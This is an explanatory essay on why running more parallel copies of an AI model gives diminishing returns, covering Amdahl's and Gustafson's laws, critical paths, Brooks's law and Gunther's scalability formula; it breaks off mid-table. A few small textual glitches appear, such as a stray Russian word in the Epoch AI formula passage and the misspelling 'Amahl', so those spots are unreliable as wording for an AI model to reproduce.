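# Diminishing returns and coordination costs when many copies of an AI work in parallel

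## What does it mean to add copies of an AI worker?

A company that has trained an AI model can run many copies of it at once, each on its own task. Adding copies gets more work done without a better model, much as a firm can hire more people instead of more capable ones. When engineers split a program across more processors, or managers add staff to a project, output usually rises more slowly than the number of processors or staff. AI copies resemble processors in some ways and staff in others, so lessons from either case apply only partly.

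### What copies share and what they don't

Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's *weights*, which determine how the model responds to text. A *copy* is one running instance of the model, and every copy uses the same weights. Willison (2024) reproduces a statement by Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that the file never changes once loaded and that every part of the system loads the same file and runs the same software. So every copy starts with whatever the model learned in training, such as good French or a knowledge of tax law.

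Copies do not share *context*, the text and data that one copy has in view, including its instructions, the documents it has opened and its own work so far. A copy that has just read a firm's accounts can answer questions about them, but another copy with identical weights cannot unless somebody sends it the accounts or a summary. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, an essay on the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, points out that many instances exist only briefly, for one subtask, with no information about where that subtask fits. The document itself, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), notes that a human employee would usually know more about the wider situation. Copies with identical weights also share blind spots as well as skills, and the constitution warns that errors can repeat across conversations.

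A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. Token counts measure both effort and cost. An *agent* is a copy that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a code runner or a browser.

### What a copy costs

Software can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) contrasts this with human reproduction, which takes nine months to produce a baby. The baby then needs years of schooling and work to become an engineer, and so does every later engineer. A developer needs to train a model only once to run many copies of it. According to *Train once, deploy many*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of specialised chips, while one running instance needs a few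 dozen.

The stock of chips limits the number of copies. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that number for 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would match that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used more tokens than a person for the same work. On software tasks that take a human an hour, it used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI settled on a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks that the AI of the time could do.

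The estimate is a headcount, calculated by dividing the tokens available by the tokens in a working day. This is a reasonable way to count workers who do separate jobs, but we can't use it to work out how much seven million of them would get done on a single project.

### Three things "more output" can mean

More copies of an AI worker can finish one job sooner, finish more jobs in the same time, or all attempt the same job so that someone can keep the best result. The gains from these uses can differ greatly, and people who argue about the value of extra copies often have different uses in mind.

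Suppose ten copies of an AI are available to fix a bug in a computer program. One copy working alone needs ten hours for a serious attempt, and one attempt in five succeeds. Four of those hours go to reproducing the bug, tracing it and testing the repair, which must be done in order. The other six go to reading separate parts of the code, which several copies can do at the same time.

- **One job sooner.** The ten copies split the reading and finish in 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 hours, about 2.2 times as fast as one copy. Even a million copies could not get below four hours. (Amdahl's law is the general form of this limit.)
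- **More jobs.** Given ten unrelated faults, the ten copies make ten attempts in the ten hours that one copy needs for one. That is ten times the work.
- **The best of many attempts.** All ten copies attack the same fault separately. The chance that every one of them fails is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one repair rises from 20% to 89%, roughly 4.5 times as high.

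The last of these figures is the least stable because it depends on how often a single attempt succeeds. If one attempt works nine times in ten, nine more can add almost nothing, but if it works one time in a thousand, ten attempts have nearly ten times the chance of success. The calculation also assumes that the attempts fail independently. Copies with the same weights may well all make the same mistake, in which case ten attempts are worth little more than one. Someone or something also has to recognise the successful attempt. A test suite can do that for a program with little effort, but a person would have to read ten rival business plans to choose between them.

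Computer scientists distinguish the first two kinds of gain as *strong scaling* and *weak scaling*. UVA Research Computing's *Parallel Performance Analysis* defines strong scaling as spreading a fixed quantity of work over more processes. In weak scaling, the work per process stays fixed, so the total grows with the number of processes. Weak scaling is generally much easier to achieve.

Commercial AI products were already using several of these arrangements in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that Grok 4 Heavy ran several agents on the same task, while Anthropic's Claude Research gave different subtasks to different agents. Working in parallel cut Claude Research's time on complex queries by up to 90%. The team of agents also beat a single agent by 90% on Anthropic's own research test, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens, and Epoch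 AI attributes much of the improvement in such systems to the extra tokens. This comparison therefore mixes the benefit of teamwork with the benefit of using more tokens.

### Speed-up, efficiency and marginal return

The standard measure of how much faster N workers finish a job is the *speed-up*, which is the time one worker needs divided by the time N workers need, or S(N) = T(1) / T(N). *Efficiency* is the speed-up per worker, E(N) = S(N) / N. If ten workers finish in a tenth of the time, efficiency is 1 and no effort is wasted. In the example of the program fault, efficiency is about 0.22.

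*Performance Analysis*, a set of university lecture slides by Rocha and Marques (2018), gives the example of a program that takes 1,000 units of time on one processor, 520 on two, 280 on four, 160 on eight and 100 on sixteen. Sixteen processors therefore give a speed-up of 10 and an efficiency of 0.63 (10 divided by 16).

That 0.63 is an average over all sixteen processors, and the last ones added contributed less. The *marginal return* is the gain from adding one more worker. Going from one processor to two raised the speed-up by 0.92. Going from eight to sixteen raised it from 6.25 to 10, a gain of 3.75, or about 0.47 for each added processor. The marginal return is a better guide than the average when deciding whether to pay for more copies.

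The same measures work for output in general, with work done per day in place of speed-up. This table uses invented numbers to show three ways a day's output might change as copies are added.

| Copies | Constant returns | Diminishing returns | Returns that turn negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| 40 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| *Gain per copy added, from 20 to 40* | *1* | *0.15* | *−0.1* |

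With constant returns, the fortieth copy adds as much as the first. With diminishing returns, each new copy adds less than the one before, and whether it is worth running depends on its price. If copies are cheap enough, an owner may reasonably run thousands of them at an efficiency that would bankrupt a firm paying human wages. With negative returns, even free copies leave the project worse off. The twenty extra copies in the last column do this because they take up more of the other copies' effort than they contribute.

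Finishing a task sooner normally means using each worker less efficiently. In *Speedup versus efficiency in parallel systems*, Eager, Zahorjan and Lazowska (1989) studied how much a program's structure determines this tradeoff. They also proved a limit on how poor speedup and efficiency can both be at once.

### More minds, faster minds, better minds

Adding copies is one way to make an AI system more capable. The usual terms for the different ways come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A *speed superintelligence* can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*). A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any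 existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Corporations come closest to it today, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, but Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any present human group.

Running more copies is the collective route, and the question is how far it can replace the other two. It starts at a disadvantage against speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one, depending on how much their individual times vary and whether they find a clever way to divide the search. The notes attribute the difference to three handicaps of groups: the task has to be divisible, the members have to communicate,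 and no single piece gets done faster than one member can do it. Groups have more varied knowledge and approaches, but the notes discount this advantage because one fast mind could try the same approaches in turn.

Up to a point, developers can run one copy faster instead of adding copies, but this also takes more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect speed to increase nearly in proportion to hardware at low speeds, and each further increase to take more hardware as speeds approach the limits of the technology. Past that point, an owner with spare chips has little choice but to run more copies.

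It is harder to reason about whether more copies can make up for lower quality. Bostrom compares differences in quality to the gap between humans and other animals, and we would not expect a larger troop of chimpanzees to discover calculus. But Bostrom also argues that the three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, despite differing in what they can do directly, because each could eventually produce the others. A large enough group of ordinary researchers might, for instance, design a better mind, but how long they would take depends on how well their efforts combine.

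### Two opposed intuitions

One intuition is that a million copies do a million times the work. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* builds this into a formula. Let T be the computing power spent on training an AI and I the computing power spent on running it. The formula assumes that doubling I doubles output, because it doubles the number of copies. It also assumes that increasing T tenfold raises output as much as increasing I by a factor of 10^c, where c is around 1. Output is then proportional to I × T^c, so if c = 1, doubling both T and I quadruples output. One doubling comes from better copies and the other from more copies. The второй doubling holds only if the copies' work simply adds up, which Epoch AI lists among the formula's unrealistic assumptions.

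Others take the intuition further. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh asks what Google could do with a million copies of its best engineers, each with skills and judgment intact. He argues that computing power would be the only scarce input, though he gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. An article in Fortune (May 2026) claims that AI has repealed Brooks's law, the software engineer Fred Brooks's rule that adding people to a late project makes it later. Its evidence is that companies investing heavily in AI models see immediate returns in research and capability. But that mostly shows that spending more produces better models, and it doesn't establish that adding many agents can rescue a late project.

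The opposite intuition is that copies will run into the same limits as human organisations. The software developer Jason Gorman, quoted in Nielsen's *The Mythical Agent-Month* (2026), wrote, "Coordinating humans or agents, it's still coordination." In his view, the lines of communication multiply with team size whether the members are humans or agents. O'Reilly's *The Mythical Agent-Month* approaches Brooks from daily practice. Its author, a programmer who runs several agents in parallel, has had to build tools to supervise the sessions and scrutinise what the agents produce.

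Human science may be a large example of diminishing returns from adding workers. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter, PhilGoetz, estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists grew by about as much, so on this estimate total progress hardly changed. The figure deserves little weight because it rests on an unpublished count from four lists of advances. PhilGoetz blames organisation, arguing that scientists cannot absorb or even notice most of what their colleagues produce. Others reply that earlier generations took the easy discoveries. If PhilGoetz is right, copies that communicate better than people could escape the decline, but if the remaining problems are harder, better communication would not remove that difficulty.

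Both intuitions are reasonable, and for some work they don't conflict. A million copies preparing a million unrelated tax returns need nothing from one another, so the optimists are right, or very nearly right, about that kind of work. A million copies editing one paragraph would mostly get in each other's way. The disagreement is about large jobs in between, such as a new operating system, a drug programme or the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI set some 10,000 agents to work on in 2026. Much of the work in these jobs can be divided, but the parts still have to fit together.

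## How much do steps that must be done in order limit the gain?

Some steps in a large job cannot start until others have finished. A programmer, for example, cannot test a fix before writing it. Extra copies of an AI can share whatever work is ready at a given moment, but they have to wait for the rest.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers met this limit in the 1960s, when some hoped to gain speed by linking many processors. Amahl (1967) argued that they would gain less than they expected. About 40% of executed instructions were for managing data, and this work seemed to have to be done in order. A special-purpose machine might halve that share, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Amdahl concluded that parallel processing could make a computer at most five to seven times as fast, even with a separate processor for managing data.

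The 1967 paper contains no equations, but the formula now called Amdahl's law follows from its argument. Suppose one worker needs one unit of time for a job, and any number of workers can split a share p of it evenly. The rest, 1 − p, is the *serial fraction*. With N workers the serial part still takes 1 − p, while the divisible part takes p/N. The speed-up is therefore

S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

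As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p).

If 95% of a job can be divided among copies and the other 5% must be done in order, sixteen copies finish in 0.05 + 0.059 = 0.109 of the original time, a speed-up of about 9.1. A thousand copies give a speed-up of 19.6, two thousand give 19.8, and no number of copies can exceed 20. The table gives the speed-up for other serial fractions.

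| Serial fraction | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

When a thousand copies are already working in parallel, cutting the serial fraction (the share of the work that must be done in order) from 5% to 1% speeds up the work far more than adding a million copies.

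The formula leaves out the time needed to divide the work and combine the results, so it can overstate the gain. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar formula for AI agents, but as a back-of-envelope aid, not a validated law. Researchers at Princeton have tested Amdahl's law itself on agent teams.

### Taking on larger jobs

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The three programs simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow, and they spent between 0.4% and 0.8% of their time on serial work. Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only about 200 for a serial share of 0.4%.

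The explanation is that Gustafson let the job grow. Scientists who get a more powerful computer rarely use it to run the same simulation faster. They run a more detailed one in about the same time. Serial steps such as loading the program take no longer than before, while the parallel part grows with the number of processors. Let s′ be the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine. In one unit of time, N processors then do as much as one processor would do in

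s′ + (1 − s′) × N

units. With s′ at 5%, a thousand copies do about 950 times the work of one, compared with the 19.6 that Amdahl's law gives for a fixed job.

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argues that the two laws are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding them. The confusion is over the serial fraction. Gustafson's 0.4% is a share of the time on 1,024 processors. A single processor would take about a thousand times as long to do the enlarged job, but the amount of serial work would be the same, so the serial share would be about 0.0004%. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 1,020.

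*Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a NASA report, distinguishes doing more work from solving a proportionally larger problem. In many scientific calculations, the work grows faster than the size of the problem. If the work grows with the cube of the problem's size, a thousand times the work handles a problem only ten times as large.

Amdahl's law applies to AI work when the owner is waiting for one particular result, such as the repair of a fault that has taken a hospital's records offline. Gustafson's law applies when the owner has a fixed period and plenty of useful work to fill it. For example, a company that gives its agents a week to look for security flaws can have a thousand copies search nearly a thousand times as much code as one copy could.

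*Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (2026) predicts that programmers will behave like Gustafson's scientists and use coding agents to take on more work. But each additional agent needs some of the programmer's attention, so on this view programmers will keep adding agents until coordinating them becomes the bottleneck. The paper's author doubts that agents will take over this coordination in the foreseeable future, which is a judgement about their abilities and doesn't follow from either law.

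### Total work and the critical path

A single serial fraction is a crude description of most projects, because in practice some people carry on with other things during the serial part instead of stopping. Computer scientists describe the job better with a graph that has a point for each task and an arrow from each task to any that must wait for it.

The *total work* in this graph, W, is the time one worker would need for all the tasks. The *critical path* is the longest chain of tasks in which each waits for the one before, and C is the time that chain takes. Westrick (2025) explains in *The Work-Span Cost Model* that N workers need at least W/N, even if they divide the work perfectly, and at least C, because the tasks in the longest chain must be done in order. The speed-up therefore can't exceed W/C.

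There is also a guarantee in the other direction. Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), proved that N workers can always finish within

C + (W − C)/N

The proof assumes that each task takes one hour and that unlimited workers would finish in C one-hour rounds. If a round contains k tasks, N workers can do it in k/N hours, rounded up to a whole number, which is never more than (k + N − 1)/N. Adding up these upper limits over all C rounds gives W/N + C × (N − 1)/N, which equals Brent's expression. The proof ignores the time workers spend communicating and fetching data.

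Consider a project with 1,000 hours of work whose longest chain is 40 hours. The speed-up cannot exceed 1,000/40 = 25.

| Copies | Shortest possible time (hours) | Brent's guarantee (hours) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 136 | 7.4 to 10 |
| 25 | 40 | 78.4 | 12.8 to 25 |
| 100 | 40 | 49.6 | 20.2 to 25 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 41.0 | 24.4 to 25 |

With ten copies, the total amount of work is the main limit, so adding more copies helps a great deal. With a hundred, most of the possible gain has already been achieved. Brent's guarantee equals the speedup Amdahl's law gives for a serial fraction of 4%, or 40 hours out of 1,000. Amdahl's law is therefore the pessimistic case here, in which no other work gets done while the chain advances. A well-organised project can do better, but it can't be more than 25 times faster than a single copy.

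Managers can waste effort by speeding up tasks that aren't on the critical path. Shortening the path itself helps only until another chain becomes the longest. If the 40-hour chain falls to 30 hours but a separate one takes 38, the project still needs 38 hours.

The number of steps that must be done in order also depends on the method. Adding 1,024 numbers to a running total takes 1,023 steps in a row. Adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs until one remains, takes the same number of additions but only ten rounds, because the additions within a round can be done at the same time. Extra copies can sometimes shorten the sequence further by doing more work in total. To find which of 32 successive changes broke a program, one tester can test the middle version, discard half the changes and repeat, which takes five tests in a row. With enough machines, a team can test every version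 at once and have the answer in the time one test takes. This uses about six times as many tests, which may be worthwhile when the copies are cheap and each test takes all night.

### What makes steps serial in practice

Many steps have to wait for a calculation to finish. When an AI model is trained, each adjustment to its weights depends on the results of earlier ones. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more computing power allows more experiments side by side, but only advances such as faster chips shorten each one. This matters for automated AI research because training runs may become the bottleneck. Software repairs also have to wait for tests. If a test suite takes an hour and a repair needs five attempts, the tests alone take five hours.

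Other steps depend on physical processes that take time. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, build them in and test them, probably several times over. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. In other cases there is no such shortcut, as when researchers must wait two years to find out whether patients in a trial are still healthy.

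The law also imposes waits that better tests would not remove. A slide from the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) contrasts software, where one agent can review another and passing the tests is enough, with finance, where a company's controller has to sign off under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounts.

### Human review of code

Currently, a person usually reads a coding agent's changes before they go into a product. According to Google Cloud, AI has moved the bottleneck from producing code to the people who review, test and integrate it. Osmani's *The Orchestration Tax is You* compares the developer to a lock in Python that lets only one thread of a program run at a time. Many agents can write code at once, but any decision that requires understanding the whole system has to wait for the same person.

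Suppose an agent takes an hour to write a change and a developer takes fifteen minutes to review it. Four copies are enough to keep the developer busy. Ten copies produce ten changes an hour, but the developer can review only four, so 48 changes are waiting by the end of an eight-hour day. Faster copies would lengthen the queue without getting more changes reviewed.

There is some evidence that this happens. *The Humans Become the Bottleneck* (nomuraya, 2026) cites a 2025 Faros AI study of more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests (packages of proposed changes), while review times rose by 91% and bug rates by 9%. That is about 64% more pull requests per completed task, so part of the extra reviewing may come from agents producing more code for the same result. But teams that use AI heavily may also differ from others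 in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the delay the agents caused.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) discusses a study in which economists found a similar pattern. The gains from AI coding tools were large for individual tasks but shrank on the way to finished software. The discussion interprets this using Amdahl's law, which also applies when a tool speeds up only part of a job. If writing code takes half the time between a request and a release, a tool that writes code instantly can at most halve the total time.

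Comparing review to a serial step is slightly too strong, however, because two reviewers can read two unrelated changes at once, even though each change has to wait for its own review. For most code, the limit is the number of reviewers, and a firm can hire more of them or let automated tests do some of their work. Review is serial only where one person has to judge how everything fits together. How much checking people can safely give up is a separate question. Lin and colleagues cite a report in which engineers used AI for about 60% of their work but could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks.

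### Does some thinking have to happen in one mind?

In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that some research must be done in order, however many people are available. The argument concerns AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Soares imagines that alignment takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years.

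The total work is 1,000 years and the critical path is 25, so the speed-up cannot exceed 40. Forty researchers could finish in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest, but even a million could not finish sooner. Soares infers that people should be reluctant to bring powerful AI closer in exchange for progress on the divisible part. If such AI were 26 years away, losing two of those years would be fatal even if all 900 divisible years were already done, because only 24 years would remain for pieces that take 25.

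A piece of research could take 25 consecutive years for at least two reasons. Soares doubts that anyone could have produced something like general relativity without spending years reworking the concepts alone. Researchers also build fields around subtly wrong ideas. In the worst case, progress then has to wait for a new generation that has learned the field's techniques but is young enough to look at the problem differently.

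One commenter on the note objects that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, while engineering divides well, as rapid technical progress in wartime suggests. Another replies that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, but that large numbers of engineers could help once somebody had worked out the basic approach. A separate objection is that nobody knows in advance which long piece of work is the right one. Divisible work may reveal it, and would then be on the critical path.

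*Coding Agents Accelerate Some Software Tasks More Than Others* ranks frontend development (coding the part of a program that users see) as the software work that agents speed up most, and research as the work they speed up least. That fits Soares's view, but it is one person's ranking, and research could come last for other reasons, such as slow experiments.

The historical examples are weaker evidence than they look, because they show how long discoveries took rather than the minimum time they required. Years of a scientist's life include teaching, sleep and waiting for letters, so the necessary chain of thought may be much shorter. The steps in a chain have to happen in order, but different thinkers can do them if each can pass on enough information to the next.

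The argument also changes when the researchers are copies of an AI. A new copy doesn't need twenty years of education, but it starts with the same weights and probably the same habits of thought, so it may not bring the fresh view that Soares expects from a new generation. If the difficulty is a long chain of reasoning, a copy that thinks faster will finish it sooner. More copies at the same speed can try many lines of thought at once, which improves the odds that one is right, but each line takes as long as before. So Soares's argument seems sound as a warning about adding researchers, but we can't infer much about AI from the figure of 25 years.

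### More copies or faster copies

An operator with a fixed number of chips can, within limits, run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. A copy writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token. Operators therefore run many copies together in a *batch*, so each read of the weights produces one token for every copy.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates how long each token takes to generate. In the simplest case, with one chip and short texts, this is either the time to read the weights or the time to do the arithmetic, whichever is longer. Reading the weights takes the same time for any number of copies, but the arithmetic takes longer with each one. By Erdil's figures, the two times are equal at about 300 copies on Nvidia's H100 chip with weights stored in 16 bits. Up to that point an extra copy costs almost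 nothing, but beyond it each extra copy slows the others without making tokens cheaper.

An operator can make each copy faster by spreading the model over several chips, so that each chip reads only part of the weights. The chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer of the model, and the delay grows with the number of chips. Eventually the delay outweighs the time saved, so any given hardware has a maximum speed, however much the operator spends. Erdil puts this maximum at 189 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 24 H100s. Faster generation also requires smaller batches, because larger ones increase the amount of data the chips must exchange. With smaller batches, each chip produces fewer tokens in total.

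Erdil's calculations for the 16-bit version of this model show that faster output costs more per token. One setup gives each user 69 tokens a second at $0.52 per million tokens, and another gives 83 at $0.70. A budget that runs 100 copies at the lower speed runs about 62 at the higher one. Each copy is 20% faster, but together they produce about a quarter fewer tokens. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test that measured the savings from sharing hardware, in which costs fell by a factor of 2.6 as simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48.

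*Speculative decoding* makes part of the chain parallel. A small model quickly drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps those that pass. Erdil estimates that this roughly doubles the speed of the largest Llama 3.1 model at the same cost per token.

AI companies now let customers pay more for faster output. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed, and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also offers up to 2.5 times. At launch in February 2026, Anthropic charged up to six times the standard rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Since May, it has charged twice the standard rate on newer Opus models, according to the guide claudefa.st. These prices may differ from Anthropic's own costs, but they are what customers have to weigh against the extra speed.

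At 2.5 times the speed and twice the price per token, a fast copy costs five times as much per hour as an ordinary one, so the same budget pays for 100 ordinary copies or 20 fast ones. This table applies these numbers to the 1,000-hour project, assuming that copies spend all their time writing tokens. Each range runs from the shortest possible time to Brent's guarantee.

| Ordinary copies | Hours to finish | Fast copies for the same money | Hours to finish |
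|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 to 136 | 2 | 200 to 208 |
| 100 | 40 to 50 | 20 | 20 to 35 |
| 1,000 | 40 to 41 | 200 | 16 to 18 |

Ordinary copies are the better choice on a small budget, because there is plenty of work to share and they do more of it per dollar. But however many are added on a larger budget, they still need 40 hours for the steps that must be done in order, which fast copies can finish in 16. Amdahl made a similar point in 1967, when he wrote that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

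Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks, where it expects speed to matter less. Paying for speed on the critical path alone could still make sense for a large team on a deadline. The chain in this example is 4% of the work, so running it at double price would add about 4% to the bill. This would cut the minimum time from 40 hours to 16, provided no other chain takes longer than 16 hours.

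Faster copies help less if part of the chain is a wait. Suppose 30 of the 40 hours go to a laboratory test and the other ten to thinking and writing. Fast copies cut those ten hours to four, so the project takes at least 34 hours. Even infinitely fast copies would need 30 hours for the test. A million ordinary copies would still need all 40, because they can't shorten either part of the chain.

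## Why can adding workers slow a project down?

Under Amdahl's law, an extra worker may not speed a project up but never slows it down. Managers of large software projects, however, have reported slowdowns. Fred Brooks ran the development of IBM's Operating System/360 in the mid-1960s. The project employed over 1,000 people at its peak, finished late, and cost several times the estimate. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks wrote that adding staff to a late project is like dousing a fire with gasoline.

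### Brooks's law

Managers estimated jobs in man-months, the work one person does in a month. Brooks objected that this unit treats people and months as interchangeable. They are interchangeable in cotton picking, where workers don't need to communicate with each other, but adding people to a software project creates extra work.

Somebody who already knows the project has to teach each newcomer the technology, the goals and the plan. The team also has to divide the job again, which wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. And more people have to keep in touch with one another. If each of n workers must coordinate with each of the others, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. Five workers make 10 pairs, 50 make 1,225, and 10,000 make about 50 million.

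Brooks gives an example in which three people have four months to do twelve man-months of work. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one, so nine man-months remain with two months until the deadline. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends the third month training them. The other two original workers finish two man-months of work that month, which leaves seven. Dividing the job up again and doing extra testing add to the remaining work, and Brooks concludes that the project will be as late as if nobody had joined.

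Training alone doesn't produce this result. The original three would have finished at the end of the fifth month. Five trained people could do the remaining seven man-months of work in 1.4 months, finishing more than two weeks earlier. Re-dividing the work and testing would have to add another three man-months to cancel that gain, and Brooks doesn't estimate how much they add. He warned that he was oversimplifying outrageously when he introduced his law that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later.

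A decision that Brooks regretted is more persuasive evidence that adding workers can slow a project down. Ten architects offered to write the specifications for OS/360 in ten months, but the schedule allowed only seven. The manager of 150 programmers offered to have them do it in that time, with the architects coordinating. Brooks accepted, partly because the programmers would otherwise have been idle. The work finished three months late, so the 150 programmers took as long as the ten architects had said they would need. Brooks estimated that the resulting muddled design added a year to debugging.

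Brooks also reproduces figures that Joel Aron of IBM collected from nine large systems. Programmers wrote about 10,000 instructions a year where they had very few interactions with one another, 5,000 where they had some and 1,500 where they had many. Systems that require a lot of interaction may also be harder to write, so we can't attribute the whole difference to time spent talking. Even people working alone slow down as programs grow. In one study that Brooks cites, a single programmer needed less than a quarter of the time to write a program half as long.

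### When does the law hold?

Brooks stated the law for projects that are already late and for work that is hard to divide. He thought the number of independent subtasks sets the maximum number of people a project can use. Below that maximum, a manager can safely choose fewer people and more months, but can't count on more people finishing in fewer months.

McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, argues that even this is too broad, because adding people does harm only near the end of a project, and only if training them takes more work than they go on to contribute. McConnell finds it absurd that newcomers would need a month of training on a project that three people started two months earlier. Managers also tend to underestimate how much work is left. A project that seems three weeks from completion may have six months left, which is plenty of time for new staff to become useful.

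McConnell also questions the experience that made the law famous. When a manager adds staff and the project misses its new date, people blame the new staff, though the date may have been impossible to meet anyway and nobody knows when the old team would have finished. This is a good objection to most anecdotes about the law, including some of Brooks's. McConnell still accepts that every project reaches a point where adding staff hinders it.

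An article in Communications of the ACM goes further and claims that a competent, well-organised manager can cut a project's time almost in proportion to the number of workers. One of its examples is a comedy video about a maid service, which is weak support because rooms are much easier to divide among workers than parts of a program.

### The surgical team

Brooks preferred small teams of excellent programmers but thought them too slow for the largest systems. OS/360 took about 5,000 man-years. Even if ten people were each seven times as productive as ordinary programmers, and easier communication multiplied their output by another seven, they would need about ten years to build it.

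His remedy came from Harlan Mills, who proposed organising programmers like a surgical team, in which one person operates and the others help. The team has ten people, but only one or two of them design the program. A chief programmer, the "surgeon", designs, writes and tests it. A copilot knows all the code and criticises the surgeon's ideas but isn't responsible for any part of the code. The other eight are an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language.

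With this arrangement, Brooks argued, a project of 200 people needs to coordinate only 20 surgeons. That reduces the number of pairs who must coordinate from 19,900 to 190. Even if everyone also talks to everyone else on their own team, the total is only 1,090. Brooks added that a large system needs one architect to design it from the top down, so that the surgeons' parts fit together. In 1975 he had little evidence for this approach. He could cite one small trial, which had gone extremely well, but none with hundreds of people.

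### The Universal Scalability Law

Computer engineers have a formula for systems that slow down as they grow. According to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), Neil Gunther drew attention in 1993 to the possibility that coordinating extra units costs more than the work they do. In the notation of *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008), Gunther's Universal Scalability Law gives the speed-up from N workers as

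S(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

The coefficient α measures *contention*, the time workers lose waiting their turn for something they share. This could be a database record that several programs need to change, or the one person who can approve programmers' designs.

The coefficient β measures *coherency* costs, the time workers spend keeping their views of the job consistent. When several processors hold copies of the same data and one changes it, the others need the new version. Brooks's programmers had the same problem with paper documents. Each had a copy of a workbook containing all the project's documents, which was about five feet thick within six months, and each had to file about 150 changed pages a day.

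David Parnas proposed that programmers should see only how their own parts connect to the others, not the internal details of the others. Brooks first dismissed the idea but conceded in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (1995) that Parnas had been right. In Gunther's formula, hiding these details lowers β because a change inside one part no longer concerns everyone.

If β is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with α as the serial fraction, as *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores* (2011) points out. To see what β changes, turn the formula upside down. The time N workers need, as a share of the time one worker needs, is

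1/S(N) = (1 − α)/N + α + β(N − 1)

The first term, the work that the workers can share, shrinks as more of them join. The α term stays the same, and Amdahl's curve flattens because that term is eventually almost all that is left. The last term grows with every new worker, because each member of a team of N has N − 1 colleagues to keep up with. Everyone, including the existing workers, therefore spends more time keeping up with colleagues as the team grows.

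The job takes least time when the saving from one more worker just equals the extra cost. The saving is about (1 − α)/N² and the cost is β. Setting them equal gives the best team size:

N = √((1 − α)/β)

With α = 0.03 and β = 0.0005, this is √1,940, or about 44 workers. The table compares the resulting speed-ups with those from Amdahl's law for the same α.

| Workers | Speed-up with β = 0.0005 | Speed-up with β = 0 (Amdahl) |
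|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
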